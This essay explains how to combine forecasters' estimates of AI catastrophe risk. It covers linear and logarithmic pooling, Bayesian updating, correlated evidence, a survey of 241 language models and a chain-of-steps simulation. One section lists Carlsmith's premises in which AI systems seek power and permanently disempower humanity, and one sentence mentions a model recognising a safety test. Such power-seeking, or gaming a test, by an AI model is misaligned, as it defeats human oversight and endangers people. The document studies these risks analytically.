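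If A and B bet as a group at their average prices, a bookmaker can use this inconsistency to guarantee that they lose money. Before the news, the bookmaker sells them a ticket for 41 cents that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, with a full refund if progress is slow. They also bet 6.75 cents at even odds that progress will be rapid, which is fair at their pooled probability of 50%. If progress is slow, they lose 6.75 cents. If it is rapid, they win 6.75 cents, but they now value the ticket at 27.5 cents and sell it back to the bookmaker at that price. They lose 13.5 cents on the ticket and 6.75 cents overall.

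External Bayesianity is the requirement that pooling and then updating give the same answer as updating and then pooling. The statistician Albert Madansky proposed it in the 1960s. RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* describes it as making the group's decisions look, to an outsider, like those of one Bayesian, someone who updates by conditional probability. Madansky proved that a linear pool can guarantee external Bayesianity only if one person has all the weight. When two people share the weight, the two orders give the same answer only if both people gave the evidence the same probability or both assign the same risk after seeing it, and A and B differ on both points.

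Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, describe a company board that averages its members' probabilities. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half thinks the reverse. Everyone considers the two factories independent, so everyone gives a 5/9 chance that exactly one succeeds. The board pays a stockbroker $20,000 for a ticket that pays $37,000 in that case, and every member approves. A year later, the board learns whether the anvil factory succeeded, so the ticket now depends only on the balloon factory. The board's average probability that the balloon factory succeeds is 1/2, so it buys a second ticket for $18,000 that pays $37,000 if the first one doesn't, bringing its total spending to $38,000 for a guaranteed $37,000.

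A defender of the linear pool can answer that the weights should change. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that the pool stays consistent if one multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the evidence, then rescales. A gave rapid progress 80% and B gave it 20%, so their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%.

Elkin and Pettigrew find this change reasonable. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who expected the win has the better record and deserves more weight on today's race. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that external Bayesianity, which keeps the weights fixed, may be the wrong requirement.

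Whether that is right for AI depends on why A predicted rapid progress. If A's views on progress and danger come from one theory of how AI works, rapid progress supports the theory, and A's opinion on danger should get more weight too. If A just follows chip production closely, predicting progress correctly is weak evidence of insight into the risk. Either way, a survey that counts every respondent equally in every wave never makes this adjustment, so we can't treat its successive averages as the changing opinion of one consistent forecaster.

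Dietrich and List also worry that if the order of pooling and updating matters, anyone who controls the release of information can manipulate the result. A laboratory with news about progress could choose whether an institute hears it before or after polling its experts.

### What averaging log-odds preserves

The logarithmic pool of A's and B's probabilities gives a 18.7% chance of catastrophe after updating on rapid progress, whether pooling or updating comes first. Pooling first gives 8.6% for rapid progress with catastrophe and 37.3% for rapid progress without it. Updating on rapid progress then gives 8.6/(8.6 + 37.3), or 18.7%. Updating first gives A odds of catastrophe of 1 to 1 and B odds of 1 to 19. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.229, which corresponds to a probability of 18.7%.

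The reason is that evidence multiplies the probability of each outcome by a likelihood L, the chance of seeing that evidence if the outcome is the true one. Rescaling comes afterwards. If everyone multiplies by the same L, then L enters the weighted geometric mean as

L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ = L^(w₁ + … + wₙ) = L,

because the weights add up to 1. Updating the pool itself would multiply it by the same L.

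Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described externally Bayesian rules more generally. Dietrich and List note that these rules include versions whose weights depend on people's opinions, and they find the extra assumptions that exclude such versions technical and not very compelling. The case for the logarithmic pool as the only acceptable rule is therefore weaker than the case for the linear pool.

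Russell and colleagues derive the logarithmic pool from conditions that are easier to judge. The group must get the same result whether it pools before or after learning a fact. Small changes in people's opinions must not make the pooled opinion jump, and the rule must treat all outcomes alike. To see why these conditions are enough, suppose everyone learns that one of two outcomes is true. Each person's opinion then depends only on the ratio between their probabilities for the two outcomes, so the group's ratio can depend only on the members' ratios. The ratio of X to Z is the ratio of X to Y times the ratio of Y to Z, so the logarithms of these ratios add. The group's log-ratio therefore has to be a weighted sum of the members' log-ratios. The argument for the linear pool applies the same algebra to probabilities, which add. If the group must also adopt the members' probabilities whenever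 they all agree on every outcome, the weights have to add up to 1.

Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* extends the requirement to information that only some members learn, and to information that no event on the group's list describes. Ordinary averaging fails all six versions of the requirement. These versions lead instead to forms of geometric averaging.

These results are limited because Genest's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the likelihoods. A and B disagree on them when the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. Both think rapid progress is certain if a catastrophe is coming, but if one isn't, A thinks rapid progress is 67% likely and B thinks it is 19% likely. Learning of rapid progress therefore multiplies A's odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and B's by 5.2. The logarithmic pool in the table handles this news consistently because the outcomes it covers include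 the speed of progress. A pool over only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" has no agreed factor by which to multiply the odds.

AI researchers often disagree in this way. When a model passes a safety test, one person may be reassured while another suspects that it recognised the test. For the theorem to apply, an organiser would have to include the test results among the outcomes and ask everyone for the probability of each combination.

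The theorem also assumes that everyone learns the same thing. For people with separate private evidence, Dietrich and List prefer the multiplicative pool, with a fixed starting distribution as an extra factor. They prove that only rules of this kind give the same result whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Separate evidence is also the usual reason for extremizing. However, the multiplicative pool overcounts shared evidence. If A and B both see a test result that doubles their odds, the pooled odds quadruple.

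### Zeros and lists of outcomes

A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the logarithmic pool 0%, and a single forecast of 100% makes it 100%, whatever the other forecasts are, unless a survey contains both. In that case the pool is undefined, because every outcome has a geometric mean of zero.

Russell and colleagues see a case for the veto if a probability of zero means that someone has evidence that rules an outcome out. Nobody has evidence like that about AI, and a respondent who types 0% may only mean "very unlikely". Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the logarithmic pool depends on which number the organiser chooses. Suppose nine forecasters give 10% and a tenth gives 0%. The logarithmic pool is 6.5% if the organiser records the zero as 0.1%, and 3.4% if the organiser records it as 0.0001%. The linear pool is 9% in both cases.

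The logarithmic pool also depends on how the organiser divides up the outcomes. Over the three outcomes in the table, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 8.6%. If the organiser asks only whether there will be a catastrophe, A still gives 40% and B still gives 1%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 7.6%.

The difference arises because disagreement lowers a geometric mean. A and B disagree about whether survival would come with rapid or slow progress, so splitting survival into those two cases lowers its combined share before rescaling and raises the share of catastrophe afterward. Splitting an outcome never raises its share, and leaves it unchanged only if everyone divides the outcome in the same proportions.

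Under logarithmic pooling, splitting catastrophe into several kinds can lower its total probability. Suppose two people each give catastrophe 10%. One gives takeover 9% and misuse 1%, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means are 3% for takeover, 3% for misuse and 90% for neither. After rescaling these to sum to 100%, catastrophe gets a total of 6.25%, although both people said 10%. An organiser could therefore lower the pooled p(doom) by listing more ways for AI to go wrong, or raise it by listing more ways for AI to go well.

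The same thing would happen to the company board. The logarithmic pool assigns 1/4 to each of the four combinations of anvils and balloons, so the board gives probability 1/2 to exactly one factory succeeding. It therefore turns down a bet that all its members favour, which is how it avoids the certain loss. Russell and colleagues use an example with only two people and three outcomes to prove that some overruling of this kind is unavoidable.

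| | Takeover | Misuse disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Forecaster 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Suppose the rule treats both people alike and all outcomes alike, and keeps any probability on which everyone agrees. Then the group's probability of "neither" is 2/7, the same as each person's. Takeover and misuse get 5/14 each, because swapping the people and swapping those two outcomes leaves the table unchanged. Now both people learn that takeover is impossible. Updating the group's probabilities gives misuse 5/9. But if each person updates first, one gives misuse 2/3 and neither 1/3, while the other gives the reverse, so by the same symmetry pooling gives misuse 1/2. No rule that meets these conditions can therefore give the same answer whether people update before or after pooling. For a group of two, Russell and colleagues prove this impossibility without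 assuming that the rule treats all outcomes alike.

### Arguments with several steps

Many arguments for AI risk have several steps, each of which must hold for a catastrophe to follow. Suppose two people treat two steps as independent. One gives each step a 90% probability, so the probability that both hold is 81%. The other gives each step 10%, so the probability that both hold is 1%. Averaging 81% and 1% gives 41%. Averaging their probabilities for each step first gives 50% per step, and multiplying those averages gives 25%.

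Both people think the first step has no bearing on the second. But the linear pool assigns 50% to the first step and 41% to both, so someone who adopted it and then learned that the first step was true would raise their probability for the second from 50% to 82%. Robert Laddaga and later Lehrer and Wagner showed that this is the normal result of linear pooling. When two people both have some weight, a linear pool preserves independence only if they agree on the probability of at least one of the events.

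The logarithmic pool does better in this example. It gives each of the four combinations of steps a probability of 25%, so the steps stay independent. Russell and colleagues cite a proof that the logarithmic pool always preserves independence when there are at most four outcomes, but not always when there are more.

Philosophers disagree about how much this loss of independence matters. Dietrich and List point out that independence can be accidental. For someone who thinks a die is fair, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three, but a group has no reason to preserve that coincidence. Elkin and Pettigrew take the problem more seriously. In their example, Bill and Sue pool their opinions about a coin and the weather, and a bookmaker is certain to take $52.50 from them. The bookmaker succeeds only because Bill and Sue price some bets from the pooled joint probabilities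 and others by multiplying the pooled probabilities of the separate events. A group that used the linear pool for every price would avoid that certain loss. In the AI example, the group could use 41% or 25%, but not both.

The gap grows with the number of steps. If one person gives 90% to each of six independent steps and another gives 50%, their probabilities for all six are 53% and 1.6%, which average 27%. Averaging their probabilities for each step first gives 70% per step, or 12% for all six. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops a "premise-based" approach, which pools the basic events first and lets those results constrain the rest. This approach would favour the 12% if the steps are separate questions. If a person's answers all reflect one general view of AI, the 27% is easier to defend, because whoever is right about the first step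 is probably right about the others.

### Accuracy

The accuracy argument for pooling supports the linear pool under squared error and the logarithmic pool under a logarithmic score. Neyman and Roughgarden give a further justification for this match. They imagine someone who knows nothing about a subject and consults several experts before making a forecast that will be scored. For each scoring rule, they define a matching pooling method that guarantees the largest possible improvement over picking an expert at random, and the improvement is the same whatever happens.

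The table applies this to A and B after they learn that progress is rapid, when A puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% and B puts it at 5%. Lower penalties are better.

| Forecast | Squared error if catastrophe | Squared error if none | Log penalty if catastrophe | Log penalty if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at random (average penalty) | 0.576 | 0.126 | 1.844 | 0.372 |
| Linear pool, 27.5% | 0.526 | 0.076 | 1.291 | 0.322 |
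| Logarithmic pool, 18.7% | 0.662 | 0.035 | 1.679 | 0.207 |

Under squared error, the linear pool beats a random choice by 0.05 whether or not there is a catastrophe. Under the logarithmic penalty, the logarithmic pool beats a random choice by about 0.17 either way. The linear pool always beats a random choice under the logarithmic penalty too, but the logarithmic pool does worse than a random choice under squared error if the catastrophe happens. Elkin and Pettigrew show more generally that, under squared error, only the equally weighted linear pool is certain to beat a random choice whenever the experts disagree.

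Pettigrew has another argument for linear pooling. If a group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members', there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, the logarithmic pool for A and B gives 8.6%, 37.3% and 54.1%. Under squared error, both would expect roughly 17%, 27% and 56% to be more accurate, which is a linear pool with 40% of the weight on A. This is a good objection to logarithmic pooling if A and B have to endorse the group's figures. It doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, because any number between two people's probabilities is a weighted average of them. The 18.7%, for instance, is a linear pool with 30% of the weight on A.

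If you consult experts, you also have a reason to distrust the linear pool. Suppose you would adopt either expert's probability if you heard only that one, and the average if you heard both. After hearing the first expert say 10%, you must expect the second to say 10% on average, because otherwise you would expect the second opinion to move you away from 10%. The same holds in reverse. Both conditions can hold only if you are sure that the experts will agree, so your policy is otherwise inconsistent. Elkin and Pettigrew report that many other pooling rules fail the same test, so it isn't an argument for averaging log-odds.

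### Which demands matter for AI risk

Russell and colleagues prove that, when there are at least three outcomes, no pooling rule can meet three conditions together: the pooled probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event (eventwise independence), pooling and updating give the same answer in either order, and no one person's probabilities always determine the result. Linear pooling violates the second condition, and logarithmic pooling violates the first.

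| Demand | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting other outcomes leaves the figure unchanged | Yes | No |
| If everyone gives an event 10%, so does the pool | Yes | Not always |
| Pooling and updating give the same answer in either order, with fixed weights | No | Yes, if all agree on the likelihoods |
| Independent steps stay independent | No | Not always |
| One answer of 0% cannot veto an outcome | Yes | No |

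Consistency under updating matters little for a one-off survey of opinion, since nobody will update the result. It matters more that the figure doesn't depend on the organiser's list of outcomes or on how somebody rounded a tiny probability. Either dependence is a serious weakness when estimates run from near zero to near certainty and there are many ways to classify AI catastrophes. The linear pool therefore suits this purpose better. Dietrich and List reach a compatible conclusion, that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent people's opinions but not as the best use of the evidence behind them.

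An institute that plans to revise its figure as evidence arrives does need consistency. It can get this from the logarithmic pool by fixing a list of outcomes in advance, including the evidence it expects to see. It can also average people's full opinions once and then update the result as one person would, which is close to what Russell and colleagues recommend. For A and B, that means starting at 20.5% and moving to 41% if progress proves rapid, without polling them again at equal weights. Both methods require people's probabilities for the evidence as well as for catastrophe, so a survey of p(doom) alone isn't enough.

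The theorems apply to groups that want a single probability. A group can instead keep the set of its members' opinions, which Elkin and Pettigrew show satisfies every demand on their list, including preserving independence. A and B would report 1% and 40% now, and 5% and 50% after learning that progress is rapid. But this approach can't discount anyone. With LeCun and Yampolskiy in the group, the set would run from below 0.01% to above 99.99%, and it would stay nearly that wide no matter how many moderate forecasters joined.

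## Models of what forecasters know in common

Eric Neyman, a computer scientist who works on the theory of forecasting, uses a coin to show why the right way to combine two forecasts depends on the evidence behind them. Somebody picks the coin's chance of heads at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Before any flips, the best forecast of heads is 1/2. A person who sees one flip land heads should move to 2/3, and a person who sees two heads should move to 3/4.

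Suppose two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each sees one flip land heads. Each then gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they watched the same flip, they know of one head between them, so the pooled forecast should be 2/3. If they watched separate flips, they know of two heads, and it should be 3/4. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 2/3 in both cases. Reaching 3/4 requires a rule that can produce a forecast outside the range of the individual ones, as extremizing does.

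### Separate evidence and a common prior

Suppose n forecasters start from the same probability of catastrophe, called the common prior, and each then finds separate evidence. "Separate" means independent given the outcome: for someone who already knew whether a catastrophe was coming, one forecaster's evidence would be no help in predicting another's. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster's odds are

odds(pᵢ) = odds(prior) × Lᵢ,

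where Lᵢ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the prior odds by every one of these ratios. Since each ratio equals a forecaster's odds divided by the prior odds, the result in logarithms is

log-odds(pool) = log-odds(p₁) + … + log-odds(pₙ) − (n − 1) × log-odds(prior).

The subtraction is there because every forecast already includes the prior. Adding n forecasts counts it n times, and it should count once.

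Suppose three people each say 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If their common prior was 1%, or 1 to 99, each of them has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. Together the three pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 1,331, which raises the probability from 1% to 93%. If their common prior was 50%, each has found evidence against catastrophe, and the pooled probability is 0.14%.

Extremizing three forecasts of 10% away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 gives a combined forecast of 3.6%, but if the prior is 1%, the combined forecast should be higher than 10%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) therefore defines extremizing as a move away from the prior. Its example is Phoenix, Arizona, where rain falls on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

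### Partly shared evidence

Most forecasters share some of their evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, works out a model in which each forecaster sees a noisy signal. The signals follow a normal distribution, centred on one value if the event will happen and on the negative of that value if it won't. If the signals are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation r, the best pooled forecast is

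log-odds(pool) = log-odds(prior) + m × (average log-odds − log-odds(prior)),

with m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Neyman assumes a prior of 50%, which has log-odds of zero and makes m the extremizing factor, but the same algebra works for any prior. The number m is the effective number of forecasters. When r = 0, it equals n, which gives the rule for separate evidence. As r approaches 1, m approaches 1 and the prior cancels out, leaving the plain average of the log-odds. The logarithmic pool is therefore right in this model when the forecasters effectively share one body of evidence.

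The table applies the formula to three people who each say 10%.

| Common prior | All evidence shared (m = 1) | Correlation of 0.5 (m = 1.5) | Separate evidence (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 27% | 93% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 3.6% | 0.14% |

The three reports are the same in every cell, so they don't determine whether the pooled figure should move up or down, or by how much. Extremizing has made some scored forecasts more accurate, but it may not do so for a question with a different prior. The multiplicative pool of 0.1%, 5% and 50% came to 0.005%, but that result implicitly assumed a prior of 50%. If the prior is 1% and each forecaster has separate evidence, the same three forecasts give 34%.

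### Treating each report as data

In the 1960s and 1970s, Robert Winkler and Peter Morris developed a more general approach, later called supra-Bayesian. A decision maker starts with their own probability and treats each forecast as data, like a reading from an instrument. If someone says 10%, the decision maker estimates how likely that person was to say so if a catastrophe is coming, and how likely if it isn't. They then multiply their own odds of catastrophe by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

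The same report can therefore raise or lower a decision maker's probability of catastrophe. Suppose they think a certain campaigner would say 30% without any particular evidence. A report of 10% from the campaigner cuts the decision maker's odds of catastrophe by a factor of almost four. The same report from someone who would say 1% without particular evidence multiplies the odds by 11. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call the report that should leave the decision maker's probability unchanged a person's "break-even" point.

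The full approach is demanding because the decision maker needs an opinion about every combination of reports they might hear. As a shortcut, Easwaran and colleagues propose the multiplicative pool, which for a yes-or-no event multiplies everyone's odds. Multiplying is exactly right if people's reports are independent given the outcome, and if the chance that someone reports a probability q is proportional to q when the event is going to happen and to 1 − q when it isn't. Two doctors who are 97% and 96% confident in a treatment would both move to 99.9%. It is reasonable to become more confident when another doctor independently agrees, but an average of their probabilities can't exceed 97%.

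The simple version has a break-even point of 50%, so it is a poor choice for rare events. For people with shared background knowledge, Easwaran and colleagues divide out the shared starting probability n − 1 times, as in the formula for separate evidence. They say this fits people who meet and agree on a probability, gather evidence separately, and come back with new figures, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have never agreed on a starting probability.

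When forecasters talk to each other, combining their reports can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose one person says 80% and two say 60%, each on separate evidence, with a shared prior of 50%. Multiplying their odds gives 90%. If the two at 60% first share their evidence, they will both report 69%, and multiplying all three odds gives 95%, because each of their reports now includes both pieces of evidence. Giving those two reports half weight each brings the answer back to 90%.

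Shared evidence can distort ordinary averages too. Suppose nine people say 30% because they all read the same essay, and a tenth person, who worked independently, says 1%. The average is about 27%, but it falls to 15.5% if the nine count as one source.

In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) checks shortcuts for combining experts' probabilities against exact answers. An assistant takes an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles, secretly marks one, and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert looks at the jar and reports the share of white marbles as the probability that the marked one is white. The assistant then fills a jar for a second expert with the marked marble and nine others. If those nine are newly drawn and both experts say 70%, the exact probability that the marked marble is white is 84%, which matches the result of multiplying the experts' odds. If the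 second jar keeps some of the first jar's other marbles, the probability falls between 70% and 84%, roughly in proportion to the number replaced.

The result is different when one expert knows more than the other. In Weatherson's last example, one expert sees 20 marbles and the other sees only ten of those, but the decision maker doesn't know which expert is which. If one says 60% and the other 80%, the right answer is 79.7%. A good approximation is to adopt whichever forecast is further from the prior, since more evidence usually moves people further. The choice therefore depends on the prior. Given forecasts of AI catastrophe of 0.1% and 50%, a decision maker with a prior of 50% would adopt the first, and one with a prior of 1% would adopt the second.

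### Evidence about how large the risk is

The rule for separate evidence gives the wrong answer for Neyman's coin. Two reports of 2/3 are odds of 2 to 1 each, so with a prior of 1/2 the rule gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5 instead of the correct 3/4. It fails because the two flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given how the next flip lands. The correct method is to multiply the two people's probabilities for each possible bias, rescale, and then calculate the chance of heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that multiplying opinions about chances in this way is equivalent to learning the other person's evidence, provided the evidence is independent given the chances and the other person started with a uniform prior.

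Evidence about AI is often of this kind. An experiment on controlling AI systems is evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and only indirectly about whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose ten researchers share the two theories from the earlier example, in which the risk of catastrophe is 80% if AI is hard to control and 1% if it is easy. They all start with a 10% probability that it is hard, so their prior for catastrophe is 8.9%. Each then finds separate evidence that raises their probability that AI is hard to control to 25%, and their probability of catastrophe to 21%.

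Each piece of evidence triples the odds that AI is hard to control. Ten pieces make this nearly certain, so the pooled risk is 80%. Applying the rule directly to the ten forecasts of catastrophe gives 99.9%, although every researcher thinks the risk is at most 80% even if AI is hard to control.

### When nobody knows how the evidence overlaps

Another approach is to look for a rule for combining forecasts that does reasonably well however the forecasters' evidence is related. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) compares each rule with an imaginary expert who has everyone's evidence and knows how it fits together. A rule's regret is the most by which its expected squared error can exceed this expert's. A rule that always gives 50% has a regret of 0.25.

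Without any restriction on the evidence, no rule for combining two experts' probabilities can guarantee a result close to what their combined evidence would support. Suppose an event will happen if two fair coins land differently, and each expert sees only one coin. Both experts say 50%, although their combined evidence shows whether the event will happen.

If one expert has all of the other's evidence and more, averaging the two forecasts has a regret of 0.0625, compared with 0.0225 for the best possible rule. Adopting the forecast further from 50% does worse than averaging, with a regret of at least 0.071. Weatherson's approximation works for marbles, but Arieli and colleagues construct a case in which the less informed expert says 20% and the better informed one says 70%, so adopting the forecast further from 50% means following the less informed expert.

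For two experts whose evidence is independent given the outcome, one suggested rule uses the average of their forecasts as a guess at the prior. With forecasts of 5% and 50%, the guess is 27.5% and the pooled forecast is 12%, lower than the linear pool's 27.5% and the logarithmic pool's 18.7%. The rule has a regret of 0.026. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) studies evidence about an unknown underlying probability, as in the coin example, and gives a rule with a regret of 0.0255.

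These guarantees are weaker than they look. Regret is the average squared distance from the ideal forecast, so a regret of 0.0225 allows a typical error of 15 percentage points. An error that size may be acceptable in a forecast of tomorrow's weather, but a guarantee that allows it is little help in deciding whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%.

Adding experts makes the problem worse. Arieli and colleagues prove that with many experts, independent evidence and an unknown prior, no rule for combining forecasts can guarantee much better results than always saying 50%. Suppose ten experts with independent evidence each forecast a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they started from a common prior of 5%, their forecasts together imply a 99% chance, but if the prior was 20%, they imply less than 0.01%. Knowing the prior would be enough to solve this problem.

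In principle, one could infer an expert's prior from their past forecasts, because a rational expert's forecasts, averaged over all the evidence they might have seen, must equal their prior. This works for rain, where the same forecaster makes hundreds of similar forecasts. AI catastrophe is a single event for which most people have published one or two figures, too few to average this way.

### Forecasters without a common prior

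People who study AI probably don't have a common prior. Someone who starts from the history of technology, in which no invention has killed everyone, will begin with a lower probability of catastrophe than someone who starts from what has happened to animals when humans moved into their habitat.

If the decision maker knows each person's prior, they can divide it out and keep the evidence, but they still have to choose a prior of their own. Suppose Ann began at 1% and Ben at 20%, and separate evidence has brought both to 10%. Ann's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, and Ben's multiplies them by 4/9. If they then shared all their evidence and accepted each other's reading of it, Ann would move from 10% to 4.7% and Ben from 10% to 55%.

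Pettigrew and Weisberg show that if the decision maker doesn't know the priors, multiplying the reports multiplies the priors too. For Ann and Ben, that gives 1.2%, lower than either of them would reach with all the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend this compromise when a person's prior reflects insight that the decision maker lacks. For example, a researcher's starting view of AI may draw on years of work with similar systems. But if a prior reflects only temperament, there is no reason to include it.

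Persistent public disagreement is evidence against the common-prior models. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with a common prior cannot go on disagreeing once their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have known for years roughly what the other thinks about AI risk and still disagree, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must fail for them. They may have different priors, or one may think the other reasons badly. Weatherson says the biggest open question for the supra-Bayesian approach is how to treat experts who know each other's views and still disagree.

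### The answers of 241 language models

Language models are a clear case of forecasters with shared evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk queried each model in November 2026, five times at each of its reasoning settings.

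At their default settings, the models gave an average answer of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. If the models' 241 answers were independent estimates, their average would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points.

Language models' estimates of p(doom) almost certainly aren't independent, because developers train the models on much of the same text, which includes published estimates and possibly the survey itself. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters, and concluded that their position is "unlikely to be an independent judgment". The 18% comes from a keyword search of short explanations, so it could miss models that relied on surveys without mentioning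 them.

The effective number of forecasters shows how much this can matter. If each of n estimates has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If n estimates have errors with equal variance and a correlation of r between each pair, their average has the same variance as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are therefore equivalent to 241/121, or about two, independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1 they are equivalent to about ten, and with 0.9, about one. These correlations are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation between the models' errors. Kauk reports a figure of 0.54, but it measures how consistent the answers are when the same query is repeated.

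Adding models would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, a million models would count as only two independent forecasters. The same limit applies to people. If the 1,321 researchers' errors had a correlation of just 0.1, because they read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, they would count as about ten independent forecasters.

Close agreement among the models doesn't show that they are accurate either, since an error they all share moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. The spread has narrowed from a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026 to 3.4 among later ones. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data or have had similar alignment training.

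More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This is harder to explain if models just repeat what people have written. The estimates of more capable models might reflect information about AI that weaker models lack, or they might reflect different parts of the same debate. Kauk proposes training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change, which could help tell these explanations apart.

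## Simulations that average risk over possible worlds

One can ask people about each step on the way to a catastrophe, rather than pool their overall estimates, then repeatedly combine randomly chosen answers and study the spread of results. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an October 2022 entry to a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would change its plans. Bates estimated the risk that an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity at about 1.6%, and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where this risk is below 3%.

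The fund soon closed, but the essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a successor contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) noted that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. Several readers of the essay liked the idea of studying a spread of risks but rejected the 1.6% figure.

### The chain and the survey

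The essay builds on a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which divides the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six claims:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand strategy.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do what people intend than to build ones that don't but still look attractive to use.
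4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each of the six claims a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true. The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10%.

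Bates dropped the first claim because the contest already assumed AGI. Bates also added a step in which nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task, because the fund treated misuse as a separate question. Then 42 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a probability for each step. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table shows the geometric mean of odds for each step.

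| Step, supposing the earlier ones hold | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than unsafe ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
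| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates simulated 5,000 chains, choosing a respondent at random for each of the six steps, using that person's probability for the step, and multiplying the six probabilities. The totals are skewed towards zero because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of 1.3% even if the sixth is at 100%. About half of the simulated chains had a total risk below 3%, and around 5% had a total of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was 9.65% and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

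The drop from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Bates presents as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, also depends on when the geometric mean is taken. The 18.7% comes from averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying, and the 1.6% from multiplying first and then averaging. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to answers near 100% when most answers are high, and to answers near zero when most are low, as the totals are. For example, the geometric mean of odds for 50% and 99% gives 91%, while their arithmetic mean is 74.5%. With arithmetic means and independent draws, the order makes no difference. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%, and Bates attributes the gap to missing answers.

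### One person who doesn't know which world is actual

Suppose one person uses the simulation to represent their own uncertainty. Each chain is then a possible world with its own risk, and the person doesn't know which world is actual. By the law of total probability, their credence in catastrophe is the average of these risks, weighted by the probability they give each world, as with the researcher who had two theories of AI. The simulated chains all have equal weight, so the credence is the arithmetic mean of their risks, 9.65%.

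One commenter on the essay showed that the credence can't be 1.6%. The simulation put 7.6% of its weight on worlds where the risk is above 35%. Even if the risk were zero in every other world, the credence would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%. The simulation also put 13% on risks between 3% and 7%, which raises the minimum to 3.05%.

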